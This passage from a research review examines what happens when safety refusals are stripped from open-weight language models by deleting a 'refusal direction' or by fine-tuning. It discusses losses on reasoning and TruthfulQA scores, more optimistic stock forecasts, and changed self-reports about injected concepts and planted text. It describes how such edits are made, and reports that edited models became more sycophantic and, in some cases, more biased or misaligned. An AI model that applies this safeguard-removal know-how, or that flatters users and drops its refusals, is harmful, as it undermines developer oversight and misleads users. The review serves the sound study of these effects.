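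KL divergence was a poor guide to changes in test scores in Young's three models, as it was in the 2024 study. The tuned edit of Mistral had a divergence of 0.317 and lowered its GSM8K score by 0.2 points, while the tuned edit of DeepSeek had a divergence of 0.043 and lowered its score by 4.5 points. Both divergences cover only the first token of an answer, and a GSM8K answer needs many correct steps after it.

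### Whether long reasoning exposes more damage

The clearest general losses come from reasoning models, with their long chains of thought. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested their four reasoning models on harder material than the 2024 tests:

- AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition with 30 problems.
- GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions that are difficult to answer even with a search engine.
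- BBEH Mini is a small selection of difficult reasoning tasks of many kinds.

Across four models and three tests, the edited model did worse in ten of 12 comparisons, typically by the 5–30% mentioned earlier. AIME alone would be weak evidence, since each problem is worth 3.3 points and a model that solves half of them would lose about 10% of its score by failing one or two more. The consistency of the drops is more persuasive, because if each score were equally likely to rise or fall, ten or more of the 12 would fall about 2% of the time. However, scores from the same edited model are not fully independent.

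One possible reason for these losses is that small errors accumulate. Suppose a solution needs n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the answer. The chance of success is pⁿ. If an edit lowers p from 0.999 to 0.998, the effect depends on the length:

| Steps | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| 500 | 60.6% | 36.8% |

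The same damage lowers the score by half a point on the short problem and by 24 points on the long one. It would barely change the score on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, where the model only has to give probabilities for a few options.

The idea that errors multiply over longer reasoning is a hypothesis, and it may not hold because real models can notice a mistake and go back. The results so far are consistent with it, since MMLU scores usually change less than GSM8K scores and losses are most regular where the reasoning is longest. But no one has tested it directly by comparing the same edited model on the same questions with long and short reasoning. Researchers could also sort the questions by how much reasoning the original model needed and check whether the loss grows with length.

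The reasoning-model experiment differs from the 2024 one in other ways that could explain the losses. For these tests, Yamaguchi and colleagues deleted a direction averaged over the chain of thought, comparing reasoning that led to refusal with reasoning that led to compliance. The two probably differ in more than the final decision, for example in how much the model discusses rules or plans a solution, so deleting the difference could damage reasoning directly. They also chose the layer for its effect on refusal and for coherent, complete output, without the 2024 study's KL limit.

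On harmful prompts that all four models had refused, deleting the chain-of-thought direction made every model more likely to run out of space before finishing its reasoning, but the rates stayed below 5%. Deleting the end-of-prompt direction had little effect on this rate in three of the models. In GPT-OSS-20B, it raised the rate from 2.4% to 39.9%, and some of the unfinished reasoning looped or turned into gibberish.

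### The drop on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA is the one test on which every model in the 2024 study did worse. If the edit had no real effect, 13 falls out of 13 would have a probability of 1 in 8,192. The drop also shrank with size in all five families:

| Family | Weights, in billions | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.8, 7, 14, 72 | 4.6, 3.7, 2.5, 1.4 |
| Yi | 6, 34 | 5.9, 3.5 |
| Gemma | 2, 7 | 5.4, 2.4 |
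| Llama 2 | 7, 13, 70 | 3.7, 1.4, 1.0 |
| Llama 3 | 8, 70 | 3.4, 2.3 |

Large models can lose points too. When Wollschläger and colleagues deleted the difference-in-means direction from four Qwen2.5 models, the largest model's score fell the most, by 7.5 points.

*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. The researchers wanted a model that would translate and summarize Swiss rulings on violent and sexual crimes without refusing. They edited Llama with software that searches for an edit that gives few refusals and a low KL divergence from the original model. Refusals on their court tasks fell from 6.8% to zero. Scores on MMLU, HellaSwag and an instruction-following test changed by less than one point each, but the TruthfulQA score fell by 7.1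 points from 71.5.

Nanfack and colleagues' edit also lowered the TruthfulQA score of the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, from 44.0 to 41.8. Deleting one direction had lowered it to 42.6. Arditi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which fine-tuning away a model's safeguards also reduced TruthfulQA accuracy. At least three quite different ways of removing refusal therefore cause the drop, whereas the mathematics losses vary greatly from one edit to another. This suggests that part of the drop comes from losing refusal or something closely tied to it. Another part is avoidable, since the trained direction described earlier reduced the drop by 40% on average while suppressing refusal about as well.

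The size of the drop is hard to translate into behaviour because of how the 2024 study scored the test. Each question comes with several true and several false answers. If T is the total probability that the model gives to the true ones and F the total for the false ones, the score is

S = T / (T + F).

Suppose T = 0.006 and F = 0.004, so S = 0.6. If the edit raises F to 0.0045 and leaves T unchanged, S falls to 0.571, a drop of about 3 points. The model is then slightly more likely to produce one of the false answers and just as likely as before to produce one of the true ones. An average drop of 3 points therefore doesn't mean that the model answers 3 more questions in 100 wrongly. The number of false statements in its free answers could change by more or less than that.

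### Why the score falls

Arditi and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA's questions are close to the topics that models refuse. Its categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, and models with and without safeguards might well answer these questions differently. The true answer is often a correction or a statement that there is no evidence, which resembles a mild refusal.

The researchers illustrate this with a question that assumes the government is lying about alien ships. The original 8-billion-weight Llama 3 disputes the assumption. The edited model says there is "no definitive proof" that UFOs are alien ships, then lists reasons why a government might hide the truth. It states the relevant fact but still goes along with the question. The edit doesn't always have this effect. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, the edited 70-billion-weight Llama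 3 replied that none exists and explained why the Earth is round.

In its short default instructions for Llama 2, Meta asks the model both to avoid harmful content and to explain why a question makes no sense instead of giving a false answer. If training taught refusing and correcting together, the model may have come to use some of the same internal signals for both, which could explain a connection between them. This evidence is circumstantial, because the instructions show what Meta asked for and not how the model computes it.

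The drop in TruthfulQA scores could instead reflect lost knowledge. For example, a model that had lost the fact that swallowed chewing gum passes through the body would be left with only the popular myth. The steady MMLU scores are evidence against a broad loss of knowledge, but they can't rule out a narrower one, because MMLU covers academic subjects rather than the popular misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests.

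The remaining explanation is that the model keeps its knowledge but becomes more likely to assert things it has reason to doubt. This would extend beyond sensitive topics. For example, an edited model might name a composer for a tune whose composer is unknown. The explanation is plausible because Son and colleagues found that safety refusals share a large component with refusals of unanswerable questions. Deleting that component could make the model less likely to say that an answer is unknown, as well as less likely to refuse harmful requests.

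These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Questions far from refused topics | Internal signal for truth | Plain questions about the same facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to refused topics | Little or no drop | Unchanged | Little change |
| Lost knowledge | Drop wherever facts were lost | Weaker | More errors |
| Readiness to assert | Drop | Unchanged | Few extra errors |

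The first column requires only TruthfulQA scores broken down by category, with no new experiments on the models. If the whole drop comes from questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, and scores on proverbs and nutrition don't change, closeness to refused topics is the better explanation.

For the second column, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that separates true statements from false ones using only the model's activations. They would train separate probes on the original and edited models, since the edit changes the activations and could make a probe built for the original less accurate. Equal accuracy would mean that the information is still there, although a probe can also detect information that the model never uses in its answers. The statements should cover the same facts as the TruthfulQA questions, because a probe's accuracy on which city is in which country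 would reveal little about whether the model has kept information on a TruthfulQA topic such as chewing gum.

Researchers should pair the probe test with free-form answers, which judges check for false claims, corrections and admissions of ignorance. A draft that a forum automatically rejected reports that probe results held steady while two of the models it tested made more false assertions. Others need to check this result before it can count as evidence.

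Ablation could also lower TruthfulQA scores by making common phrases slightly more probable, since the false answers are often familiar phrases. The lower score would then not reflect a change specific to truth. Researchers could rule this out by comparing true and false answers of equal length and familiarity, or by using a control edit that changes the model's predictions by a similar amount without removing refusal.

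The present evidence fits a change in what models are willing to say better than a general loss of knowledge. The MMLU scores and the UFO answer both support this reading, though the scores are indirect evidence and the answer is a single example. Wuhrmann and colleagues conclude from their 7.1-point drop that the edit reduces truthfulness somewhat, but their own court task complicates that conclusion. An automatic judge flagged 12.3% of the original model's summaries for leaving out or softening explicit details, compared with 3.7% of the edited model's. The judges did not agree well on this measure, and the two models' summaries differed in length, but a manual check found cases where the original model omitted crucial facts about an offence and the edited model kept them. The same edit may therefore make a model less likely to correct a false assumption and more likely to report an unpleasant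 document accurately, and a single truthfulness score would not show both effects.

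## Effects on judgement under uncertainty and social behaviour

Knowledge and mathematics tests have right answers, so an edit could leave a model's scores on them unchanged and still affect how it behaves when nobody knows the answer, or when a user hopes to hear a particular one. Fafuła looked for such changes by having original and abliterated models forecast share prices. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) suppressed refusal in three models and then tested them for flattery, bias and moral judgement.

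### A task with nothing to refuse

Fafuła tested Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters), Qwen3 (30 billion parameters), and an abliterated copy of each. Each model made weekly up-or-down predictions for 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks. It made every prediction five times, for a total of 5,400 predictions per model and 21,600 overall.

Each call was the last step of a process that first produced analysts' briefs and a written debate about the stock. Fafuła saved this material and gave all four models the same text. Each model had to make the call, state its confidence, give its reasons and criticise its own decision.

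In Fafuła's comparison, the original models answered all 10,800 of their calls, as the edited models did, so a change in refusals can't explain any difference in their answers. Refusals can hide what a model would have answered. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a study of stereotyping, models refused 16.1% of the prompts in one decision task. When they did answer, they chose the stereotypical option about 98% of the time, so stereotyped answers made up about 82% of all responses. If an edit removed the refusals and the models answered the extra prompts in the same way, that share would rise to about 98%. The models would seem more biased, although their preference for the stereotype hadn't changed.

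The direction of a share price over one week is also close to random, so ability can't make one model much better than another at predicting it. If two models are given the same text and their predictions consistently differ, the difference mostly reflects their biases.

### More upward calls from both edited models

Before collecting the data, Fafuła preregistered the prediction that the edited models would be more optimistic, and the results confirmed it. Out of 5,400 calls per model, the edited Gemma made about 660 more upward calls than the original Gemma (12.2 percentage points), and the edited Qwen made about 400 more than the original Qwen (7.4 points).

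The number of calls overstates the certainty of these results, because the 60 stocks in a given week share the same market news and the five attempts at each call share the same text. Fafuła therefore treated the 18 weeks as the independent units when estimating the uncertainty, and the estimated ranges still excluded zero for both pairs. In each pair, the edited model was more optimistic in 16 of the 18 weeks and at most 2.3 points less optimistic in the other two. If each week were equally likely to go either way, the edited model would be more optimistic in 16 or more weeks less than once in 1,000 tries.

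The other findings are weaker because they don't confirm a prediction made in advance. Both edited models gave longer justifications, and both used fewer words expressing doubt when they criticised their own decisions. Fafuła calls these two results exploratory. Stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen.

The edited Gemma gave lower confidence figures but used fewer hedging words, so at least one of these must be a poor measure of how sure the model was. The count of hedging words relies on a fixed list, so it would miss doubt expressed in other words. The confidence figures are no more reliable, since Fafuła found that the edited models acted as decisively as the originals, whatever confidence they stated.

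### Rising prices, damage and released opinions

The market rose for most of the 18 weeks, which might seem to explain the optimism. But the original and edited models read identical evidence about the same market, so rising prices alone can't open a gap between them. The gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell:

| Model | Extra upward calls, rising weeks | Extra upward calls, falling weeks |
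|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | +13.8 points | +9.0 points |
| Qwen3 | +5.9 points | +10.3 points |

These figures and the overall averages imply about 12 rising weeks and six falling ones. Six is a small sample, and because prices mostly rose over the period, the briefs may have been fairly cheerful even in falling weeks. The gap might differ after months of bad news.

The split between rising and falling weeks shows that the edited Gemma seemed to be the better investor because it bet more on rising prices during a period when they mostly rose. Its calls gained an average of 0.57% a week in rising weeks and lost 0.61% in falling weeks, while the original stayed within 0.05% of zero in both. There were twice as many rising weeks as falling ones, so the edited model gained almost 0.2% a week on average. With equal numbers of each, its average would be −0.02%.

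General damage is harder to rule out. Fafuła argues that a damaged model would give erratic or badly formatted answers, whereas all four models followed the required format every time and the edited Qwen matched the original on the ability checks. This rules out crude damage. But a model that had become worse at detecting a warning buried in a long debate would also make more upward calls, consistently and in the correct format.

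The same publisher's edit of a smaller model, Gemma 4 12B, caused damage that a format check could miss. According to the community comparison on Hugging Face, that edit lowered the model's scores by 14.3 points on TruthfulQA and 8.1 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The edited model's reasoning got stuck in loops 24% of the time, yet its accuracy on the school mathematics problems it answered fell by only 0.7 points. The larger Gemma may have escaped such losses, but the forecasting study can't show this. Researchers could test it by adding invented good or bad news to the briefs and checking whether the edited model's forecasts change less than the original's.

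Fafuła rejects the possibility that the edit revealed an optimistic opinion that had been suppressed in the original models. Fafuła argues that nothing was suppressing an opinion, since the original models never refused, and that removing suppression should have raised confidence everywhere, whereas confidence moved in opposite directions.

Neither reason is decisive. A model can be guarded without refusing, for example about anything that resembles financial advice. Its activations may then have a substantial component along the refusal direction that is still too small to trigger a refusal, and ablation would remove that component too. Anyone with the weights and the prompts could measure its size. The opposite shifts in confidence count against the simple explanation that ablation makes a model less inhibited. But both models also used fewer words of doubt and gave longer justifications,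 as that explanation would predict.

Fafuła also accepts that the change may have little to do with finance. The edited models might be more positive or agreeable in general, and only tests on other subjects could show this.

### Two edits by one publisher

The agreement between the two pairs is weaker evidence than the number of calls might imply. If abliteration raised or lowered each model's optimism at random, it would still raise both one time in four. Fafuła also tested only one task, in Polish, with the model in one assigned role and at one sampling setting.

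The publisher of both edited models calls its edit of another Qwen model a "crude, proof-of-concept implementation", according to the post *what does abliteration actually cost*. A more carefully chosen direction might have changed the forecasts less.

The most important gap is the lack of a random-direction control, which would test whether any edit of similar size makes these models more optimistic. The random deletions in Llama 3.3, described earlier, caused no such consistent shift, but that test measured a different behaviour in a different model, so it cannot replace the control.

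Fafuła suggests testing the geometry as a next step. Researchers could compute a direction for optimism and measure its overlap with the refusal direction. To explain the extra upward calls, the overlap formula would have to predict a positive change along the optimism direction in both models. A similar calculation for confidence would have to give opposite signs in the two models. A match would support the idea that the deletion shifts these readings directly, but a mismatch wouldn't refute it, because the moral-judgement result in Llama 3.1 shows that an edit can affect a task even when there is little overlap.

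### Flattery, bias and moral judgement

Siu and colleagues tested five methods of suppressing refusal on Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). Two of the methods delete a component. Ordinary directional ablation does this at every layer, while the affine version does it at one layer and adds back the component's average over harmless prompts. The other three methods are forms of steering. In the standard setting, each edit had to meet the same KL limit as in the 2024 study.

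The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models answered, on the prompts that Siu and colleagues used to choose the settings:

| Model | Ordinary deletion | Affine deletion | Best of three steering methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | No edit met the limit | 54.2% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5% | 64.5% | 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.7% | 60.8% | 3.6% |

Only deletion suppressed refusal to a useful degree, so the evidence about losing refusal comes from five runs, two with ordinary deletion and three with the affine version.

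Unfortunately, the summary of side effects pools all five methods. Siu and colleagues squared each change in score, averaged the squares and took the square root, so that gains and losses don't cancel. They did the same for attempts to reduce hallucination (made-up or unsupported answers) and bias, using the same methods and models. The changes below are in percentage points, and the last column gives the harmful share of the squared changes when refusal was the target:

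| Side effect on | Target: refusal | Target: hallucination | Target: bias | Harmful share, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviour | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 99% |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 92% |
| Honesty and factuality | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 30% |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 93% |

The reasoning scores hardly changed, consistent with the small changes Arditi and colleagues found on most of their tests. Social behaviour changed most, and almost entirely for the worse. It worsened most clearly on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and user retention (encouraging a sense of friendship, for instance by answering as if human).

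Deletion probably had a larger effect than 12.9 points, because that figure also includes the steering runs, which barely affected refusal and may have changed little else. If only the five deletion runs out of 14 had any effect, the typical change in those runs would be 12.9 × √(14/5), or about 22 points.

The hallucination and bias columns serve as a rough control, since none of the five methods deletes a random direction. They are arguably a stricter control than a random direction would be, because their vectors came from real differences between prompts. Targeting refusal changed social behaviour about three times as much as targeting hallucination or bias. But the edits also changed refusal more than any other behaviour, so part of the difference may only reflect stronger interventions.

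The social scores are reported to more decimal places than their precision justifies. Each behaviour had about 110 test prompts, the models wrote at most 64 tokens per answer, and GPT-4o judged the answers. In earlier work, GPT-4o's agreement with human judges on this test averaged a kappa of 0.71. If a model agrees with the user first and objects later, the token limit might cut off the objection and cause the answer to be counted as flattery.

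The researchers measured explicit bias by asking models to agree or disagree with toxic statements about groups of people, and tested moral judgement with short everyday dilemmas. Both became much worse in Llama 3.1 and hardly changed in Qwen2.5. The largest loss on the moral test after suppressing refusal was 26%. Two losses of 26 points in Llama's deletion runs, with no change in any other run, would be enough to produce the pooled figure of about 9.7.

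The finding for Llama is more credible because Reblitz-Richardson also found that Llama 3.1 made less accurate moral judgements after ablation. Abliteration may therefore make Llama 3.1 less moral or more prejudiced, but it does not reliably do so across models.

Honesty and factuality scores mostly improved. This category combines TruthfulQA with a test of whether a model quietly changes an opinion's meaning when rewording it. Since other studies found lower TruthfulQA scores after similar edits, the improvement probably came from the rewording test. If edited models soften opinions less often, that would be consistent with the Swiss court study, in which the edited Llama 3.3 omitted fewer unpleasant details from its summaries.

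A general loss of willingness to object can't explain all these results, because Qwen2.5 became more sycophantic with almost no change on toxic statements. It could explain some of them, since correcting a false assumption, disagreeing with a flattered user and rejecting a toxic statement all require a model to oppose the text in front of it. It could also explain the upbeat share forecasts if the edited models gave less weight to warnings.

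How researchers apply the deletion affects the size of its side effects. Removing the KL limit made the edits suppress refusal more strongly but often more than doubled the side effects. Siu and colleagues also tried a conditional version that acts only when a prompt's activations resemble those of harmful requests. It suppressed refusal about as well as the edits without the limit, with side effects close to those of the standard setting. An ordinary abliterated model can't apply the deletion conditionally, because the deletion is built into its weights and affects every prompt.

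The conditional edits still had side effects, even though their check distinguished harmful requests from everyday instructions almost perfectly in Llama and Qwen. Presumably some prompts about bias, morals or friendship resembled harmful requests closely enough to trigger the edit.

The affine edit suppressed more refusal per point of side effects than ordinary deletion did, with ratios of 7.9 versus 6.7 in Llama and 9.7 versus 4.6 in Qwen. This is the result we would expect if Marshall and colleagues are right about the harmless average. But the affine edit also acted at only one layer and suppressed less refusal overall, and either difference could have improved its ratio.

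### Removing refusal by training

Developers and users can also remove refusal by training a model to comply. If models trained this way also become more flattering or optimistic, the loss of refusal itself may be the cause. If only ablation has these effects, the cause is more likely to be whatever else the deleted direction represented.

Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, removed refusal from the same six models by both routes. Three were ordinary chat models and three were reasoning models, with 4 to 14 billion weights. One copy of each underwent weight orthogonalization, and another was fine-tuned on mostly harmless text with a few harmful examples. The average changes were:

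| Measure | Orthogonalization | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| False answers on TruthfulQA | +3.6 points | +8.9 points |
| Summaries with factual errors | −1.7 points | +41.2 points |
| Score on seven general tests | −2.2% | −13.4% |

Fine-tuning and orthogonalization both increased false answers on TruthfulQA in all six models. This fits the earlier evidence that part of the TruthfulQA drop comes from losing refusal, whatever the method. Fine-tuning also made summaries far less accurate, but orthogonalization left them about as accurate as before, so losing refusal can't be the main cause of the summary errors.

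Even the agreement on TruthfulQA is ambiguous, because fine-tuning did so much general damage. For instance, it lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's score on an instruction-following test from 79.9 to 30.9, while the orthogonalized model scored 80.3. A model damaged that much may repeat more misconceptions for reasons unrelated to refusal.

Companies also train "helpful-only" models, which learn to follow instructions without learning to refuse. These provide a better comparison, because their training is meant to keep them capable. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that, before any further fine-tuning, a second model classified 7% of a helpful-only GPT-4o's answers to open-ended questions as misaligned, meaning at odds with what developers intend. The researchers found the misalignment in a few narrow areas and attribute it to the helpful-only training.

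Fine-tuning on some ordinary human-written data could then make the helpful-only model worse, raising its score to as much as three times the original level. OpenAI saw a related pattern when it rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers or insecure code. The model began to misbehave more widely, and the effect was strongest in its helpful-only version.

These models had refusal removed by training rather than by deleting a direction, so broad changes in behaviour can accompany that method too. But the measure doesn't cover share forecasts or flattery, and training a model to comply with everything may teach it more than not to refuse. For example, it might learn that it is the kind of assistant that doesn't mind causing harm.

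Evidence on financial decisions comes from adding safety training rather than removing refusal. *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) found that training a model to be harmless, helpful and honest made it invest more cautiously. The model without this training put the most money into risky assets, and the most heavily trained one put in the least, even when instructed to like risk. Removing refusal might therefore also remove some of that caution.

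This would still not fully explain Fafuła's result. Caution about risk is different from an expectation about prices, since a cautious investor may expect shares to rise and still buy few of them. In the Warsaw task, predicting a fall was as much of a bet as predicting a rise. Training for helpfulness and honesty may also have contributed to the caution, and abliteration doesn't aim to remove helpfulness or honesty.

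A direct test would compare three copies of one model on the same forecasting task: one with the refusal direction deleted, one trained to comply, and one with a control direction of similar size deleted. The original briefs and debates are proprietary, so other researchers would have to build their own version of the task.

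## Effects on what models say about their own states

Chat models learn stock refusals and stock phrases about themselves, and often combine them, as in "As an AI, I don't have feelings". When Nina Rimsky subtracted a refusal vector from Llama 2 in 2023, the model claimed to be sad and conscious. Such claims are hard to score because nobody knows the right answer. Two later experiments avoid this problem by asking models about something the researchers did to them.

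### Detecting an injected concept

Both experiments adapt tests of Anthropic's Claude models that *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) describes. In one, Lindsey computed a vector for a word such as "bread" by taking the model's activation for "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. To pass, the model had to report a thought before naming it, because a model that had already written "bread" could infer from its own text that something was wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 passed in about 20% of trials and raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

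*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* repeated the test on Gemma3-27B with 500 concepts, and then on the abliterated version described earlier. Both models received twice the concept vector, an injection strength of 2:

| Response | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a thought after an injection | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Reports it and names the concept | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| Reports a thought without an injection | 0% | 7.3% |

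Correct detections rose almost sixfold, but the reports became less trustworthy. If half the trials contained an injection, about one in ten of the edited model's reports would be false. The edited model was no better at naming the concept it detected, doing so in 38% of its correct detections, compared with 43% for the original.

The choice of injection strength makes the gain look larger. The researchers compared the models at strength 2 because the edited one loses coherence at higher strengths. They call this "brain damage", a term Lindsey also uses for Claude models that become absorbed in the injected concept or write garbled text. At strength 4, the original Gemma detects about 38% of injections, still without false alarms. Subtracting false alarms from detections gives the edited model a score of 56.5 at strength 2, which is 46 points above the original at the same strength but only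 18 points above the original at strength 4.

Part of the edit's effect may be to make Gemma more sensitive to an injection of a given size. Ablation shortens the activation vector, so the same injection makes up a larger share of what remains. This would act like a stronger injection, which fits both the extra detections and the earlier loss of coherence. Greater sensitivity can't explain the false alarms, which occur without an injection.

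### Four more models and a control

The researchers repeated the comparison on Ministral-8B, Yi-1.5-9B, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B, using the simpler edit with one strength per model. To save time, they estimated detection from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" instead of reading full answers. Each model's largest gain in detections minus false alarms ranged from 14.6 points in OLMo to 58.2 in Gemma.

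These are peak values, each from the best combination of layer and injection strength, and each combination had only ten trials without an injection. The effect is well supported in Gemma, where the average gain at strength 2 was 32.9 points, but doubtful in OLMo, where the average gain at that strength was negligible.

As a control, they deleted a random direction, scaling the edit to match the size of the real one. In most combinations, this left the score at or below the original model's, so probably not just any edit of that size improves detection.

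Two edits of the same length can disturb a model by different amounts. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), another study of what models can report about their own computation, tried to match its controls by their impact on the model, but succeeded for only one of its eight models.

### A learned habit of denial

The proposed explanation is that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts or inner states, so they answer "No" even when they could detect the injection. Deleting the refusal direction would then weaken this habit of denial.

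The researchers tested this explanation without deleting anything, by training the five original chat models on sets of about 1,000 answer pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. In one set, the preferred answers affirmed inner states and the rejected ones denied them. In another, the preferred answers affirmed only something that plays the same role as a human state.

At strength 2, the more cautious affirmations improved the detection score in all five models, and the direct ones improved it in four. False alarms stayed near zero. Training on emotional language also increased reports of injected thoughts, but false alarms rose sharply. Training on tentative language had no effect. The improvement therefore seems to depend on affirming inner states rather than on a more expressive style.

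Other work also suggests that models can detect more than they report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites *Latent Introspection* (2026), in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model usually denied an injection even though its middle layers showed signs of detecting it. Adding accurate information to the prompt about how introspection might work raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% without changing the model's weights.

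Lindsey's results on helpful-only versions of Claude are more mixed. Three versions reported thoughts much more often with an injection than without one. Some others often reported thoughts when none had been injected, so reducing a model's denials doesn't by itself make its reports accurate.

The denial hypothesis also leaves the internal mechanism unclear. In the original Gemma, certain features in the later layers promote "No" by default, and an injection suppresses them. These features work much the same way in the edited model, and the same layer (45 of 62) still matters most for detection, so the default "No" evidently survived the edit. The researchers suggest that the edit may have opened other routes for evidence of an injection to reach the answer.

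The effect was also larger than the geometry would have suggested. The main direction along which the concept vectors vary lines up closely with the difference between detected and undetected concepts, but its cosine with the refusal direction is only −0.09. *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) found a similarly small cosine, 0.063, between refusal and a direction for self-examination in a 70-billion-parameter model. As with moral judgement in Llama 3.1, a small overlap didn't rule out a side effect.

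A further check would be to inject concepts while asking the edited Gemma unrelated questions whose correct answer is "No". Lindsey did this with Claude Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "Yes" answers. The edited Gemma might answer "Yes" more often if the edit has made it less likely to deny things in general.

### Recognising planted text

In the second experiment, reported in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) forced models to begin their answers to harmful requests with a compliant opening and let the models continue from there. They then asked the models, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" For comparison, they asked the same question about answers the models had written without a forced opening.

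The measure was how much more often a model claimed its own answers as intended than it claimed planted ones. A large positive difference means the model can tell the two apart. None of the ten unedited models did so reliably. When the planted opening had changed whether the answer was safe, the models still claimed an average of 25.3% of the planted answers as intended.

Nguyen and colleagues then applied weight orthogonalization to six of the models, and deleted ten random directions, one at a time, from five of them. The table gives the difference in percentage points over all 1,085 prompts:

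| Model | Original | Refusal direction deleted | Random direction deleted (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.6 | −0.1 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1 | −1.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.8 | 0.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.1 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.1 | 2.4 | 17.6 |

Deleting the refusal direction nearly eliminated the difference in five of the six models. The sixth, Qwen3-32B, had almost no difference to begin with on the full set of prompts. Scores on a sample of 1,000 MMLU questions, which test general knowledge, stayed within 2.1% of the original in all six models, so an auditor who relied on MMLU would have missed the effect.

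In Gemma-3-27B, deleting any of ten random directions left a difference of at least 14.7 points, so the drop to 2.4 seems specific to the chosen direction. But none of the candidate directions for this model met the 2024 limit of 0.1 on KL divergence, or even a relaxed limit of 0.5, and the chosen one had a divergence of 0.742. The edit therefore changed much more than refusal, and some of those other changes may have affected the answers about planted text.

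The two smaller Qwen models and Llama had directions that met the strict limit, but deleting random directions also removed about 60% of the difference in Llama, 77% in Qwen3-8B and all of it in Qwen3-14B. This is surprising because a random direction normally accounts for a tiny fraction of an activation.

The ten random directions also gave very similar results. In Qwen3-14B, all ten differences were between −4.4 and −1.8. If ten unrelated directions have nearly the same effect, the cause may be something the edited models share, such as a step in preparing or running them, rather than the deletion itself. Researchers could check this by putting the original weights through every step except the deletion. Until someone does, the Qwen3-14B result is poor evidence that refusal in particular matters.

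### Whether the models recognised anything

The unedited models' explanations suggest that refusal is part of why they disown planted answers. When disowning one, Llama models cited their policies or ethical guidelines 51% of the time, and Gemma models blamed a failure of their safety protocols 53% of the time. They may have disowned the text because it was harmful, without recognising that someone had planted it.

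Nguyen and colleagues tested this by planting harmless text of the same length. The two smaller Qwen models claimed this text as their own as often as they claimed their actual answers, to within a percentage point, so they evidently disowned the harmful text because it was harmful rather than because it was planted. The Gemma models, by contrast, disowned the harmless text more often than the harmful text. But the harmless text was unrelated to the request, so a model could notice the mismatch just by reading the conversation.

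Lindsey's version of the test provides better evidence about internal states. Lindsey made Claude Opus 4.1 answer with an out-of-place word, "bread", and the model said afterwards that this was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the "bread" vector into the activations before the word, the model accepted the word as intended. The text was identical in both cases, so the different answers must have come from the earlier activations. The study of harmful text has no equivalent step.

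The edit also changes the answers being compared. An unedited model mostly refuses when it answers freely, so the comparison is between a refusal and a harmful answer. An edited model usually complies in both cases, so the two answers are similar, and this alone could shrink the difference. A fairer test would ask the original and edited models about the same saved conversations.

This can't be the only cause, because the edited models also treated planted text differently. Llama claimed 28.6% of planted answers before the edit and 60.6% afterwards, while the share of its own answers that it claimed rose only from 56.2% to 60.6%. In Gemma-3-12B, however, the difference disappeared because both rates fell to about 18%.

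Most of the replies that a classifier counted as claims by the unedited Qwen models restated ethical principles. Only 10.6% were plain statements that the planted answer was intentional. The replies also depended on how the question was worded. When asked whether anyone had tampered with their responses, the Qwen models almost always answered no, whether the text was their own or planted.

### Opposite effects on two kinds of self-report

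Gemma 3 27B appears in both studies. Both scores in the table subtract one rate from another, so a model that answered at random would score about zero:

| Test | Answer that correctly reports the intervention | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected concept | "Yes, I detect a thought" | 10.8 | 56.5 |
| Planted text | "No, I didn't mean to say that" | 13.1 | 2.4 |

Both edits are called abliteration, but the first used a tuned set of 62 vectors and made one kind of self-report much more accurate, while the second removed a single vector completely and made another kind less accurate.

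The explanation for much of the pattern may be that the original models tend to deny or disown things in both tests. This makes them less accurate when the correct answer is "Yes, I detect a thought" and more accurate when it is "No, I didn't mean to say that". An edit that weakens the tendency would therefore help on the first test and hurt on the second, without changing how much the model can detect about itself. Llama and the two smaller Qwen models claimed planted text as their own more often after the edit, which fits this explanation.

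A simple shift towards "Yes" explains Gemma's results less well. After the edit, the 27-billion-parameter model claimed planted text as its own slightly more often (40.2%, up from 35.4%) but claimed text it had written less often (42.6%, down from 48.5%). A shift towards "Yes" would have raised both rates. In the injection test, a shift large enough to add 53 percentage points of correct detections should also have pushed false alarms above 7.3%. Researchers could separate the effects by running both tests on the same edited model and rewording the questions so that the correct answer is sometimes "Yes" and sometimes "No".

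### A description that no longer fits

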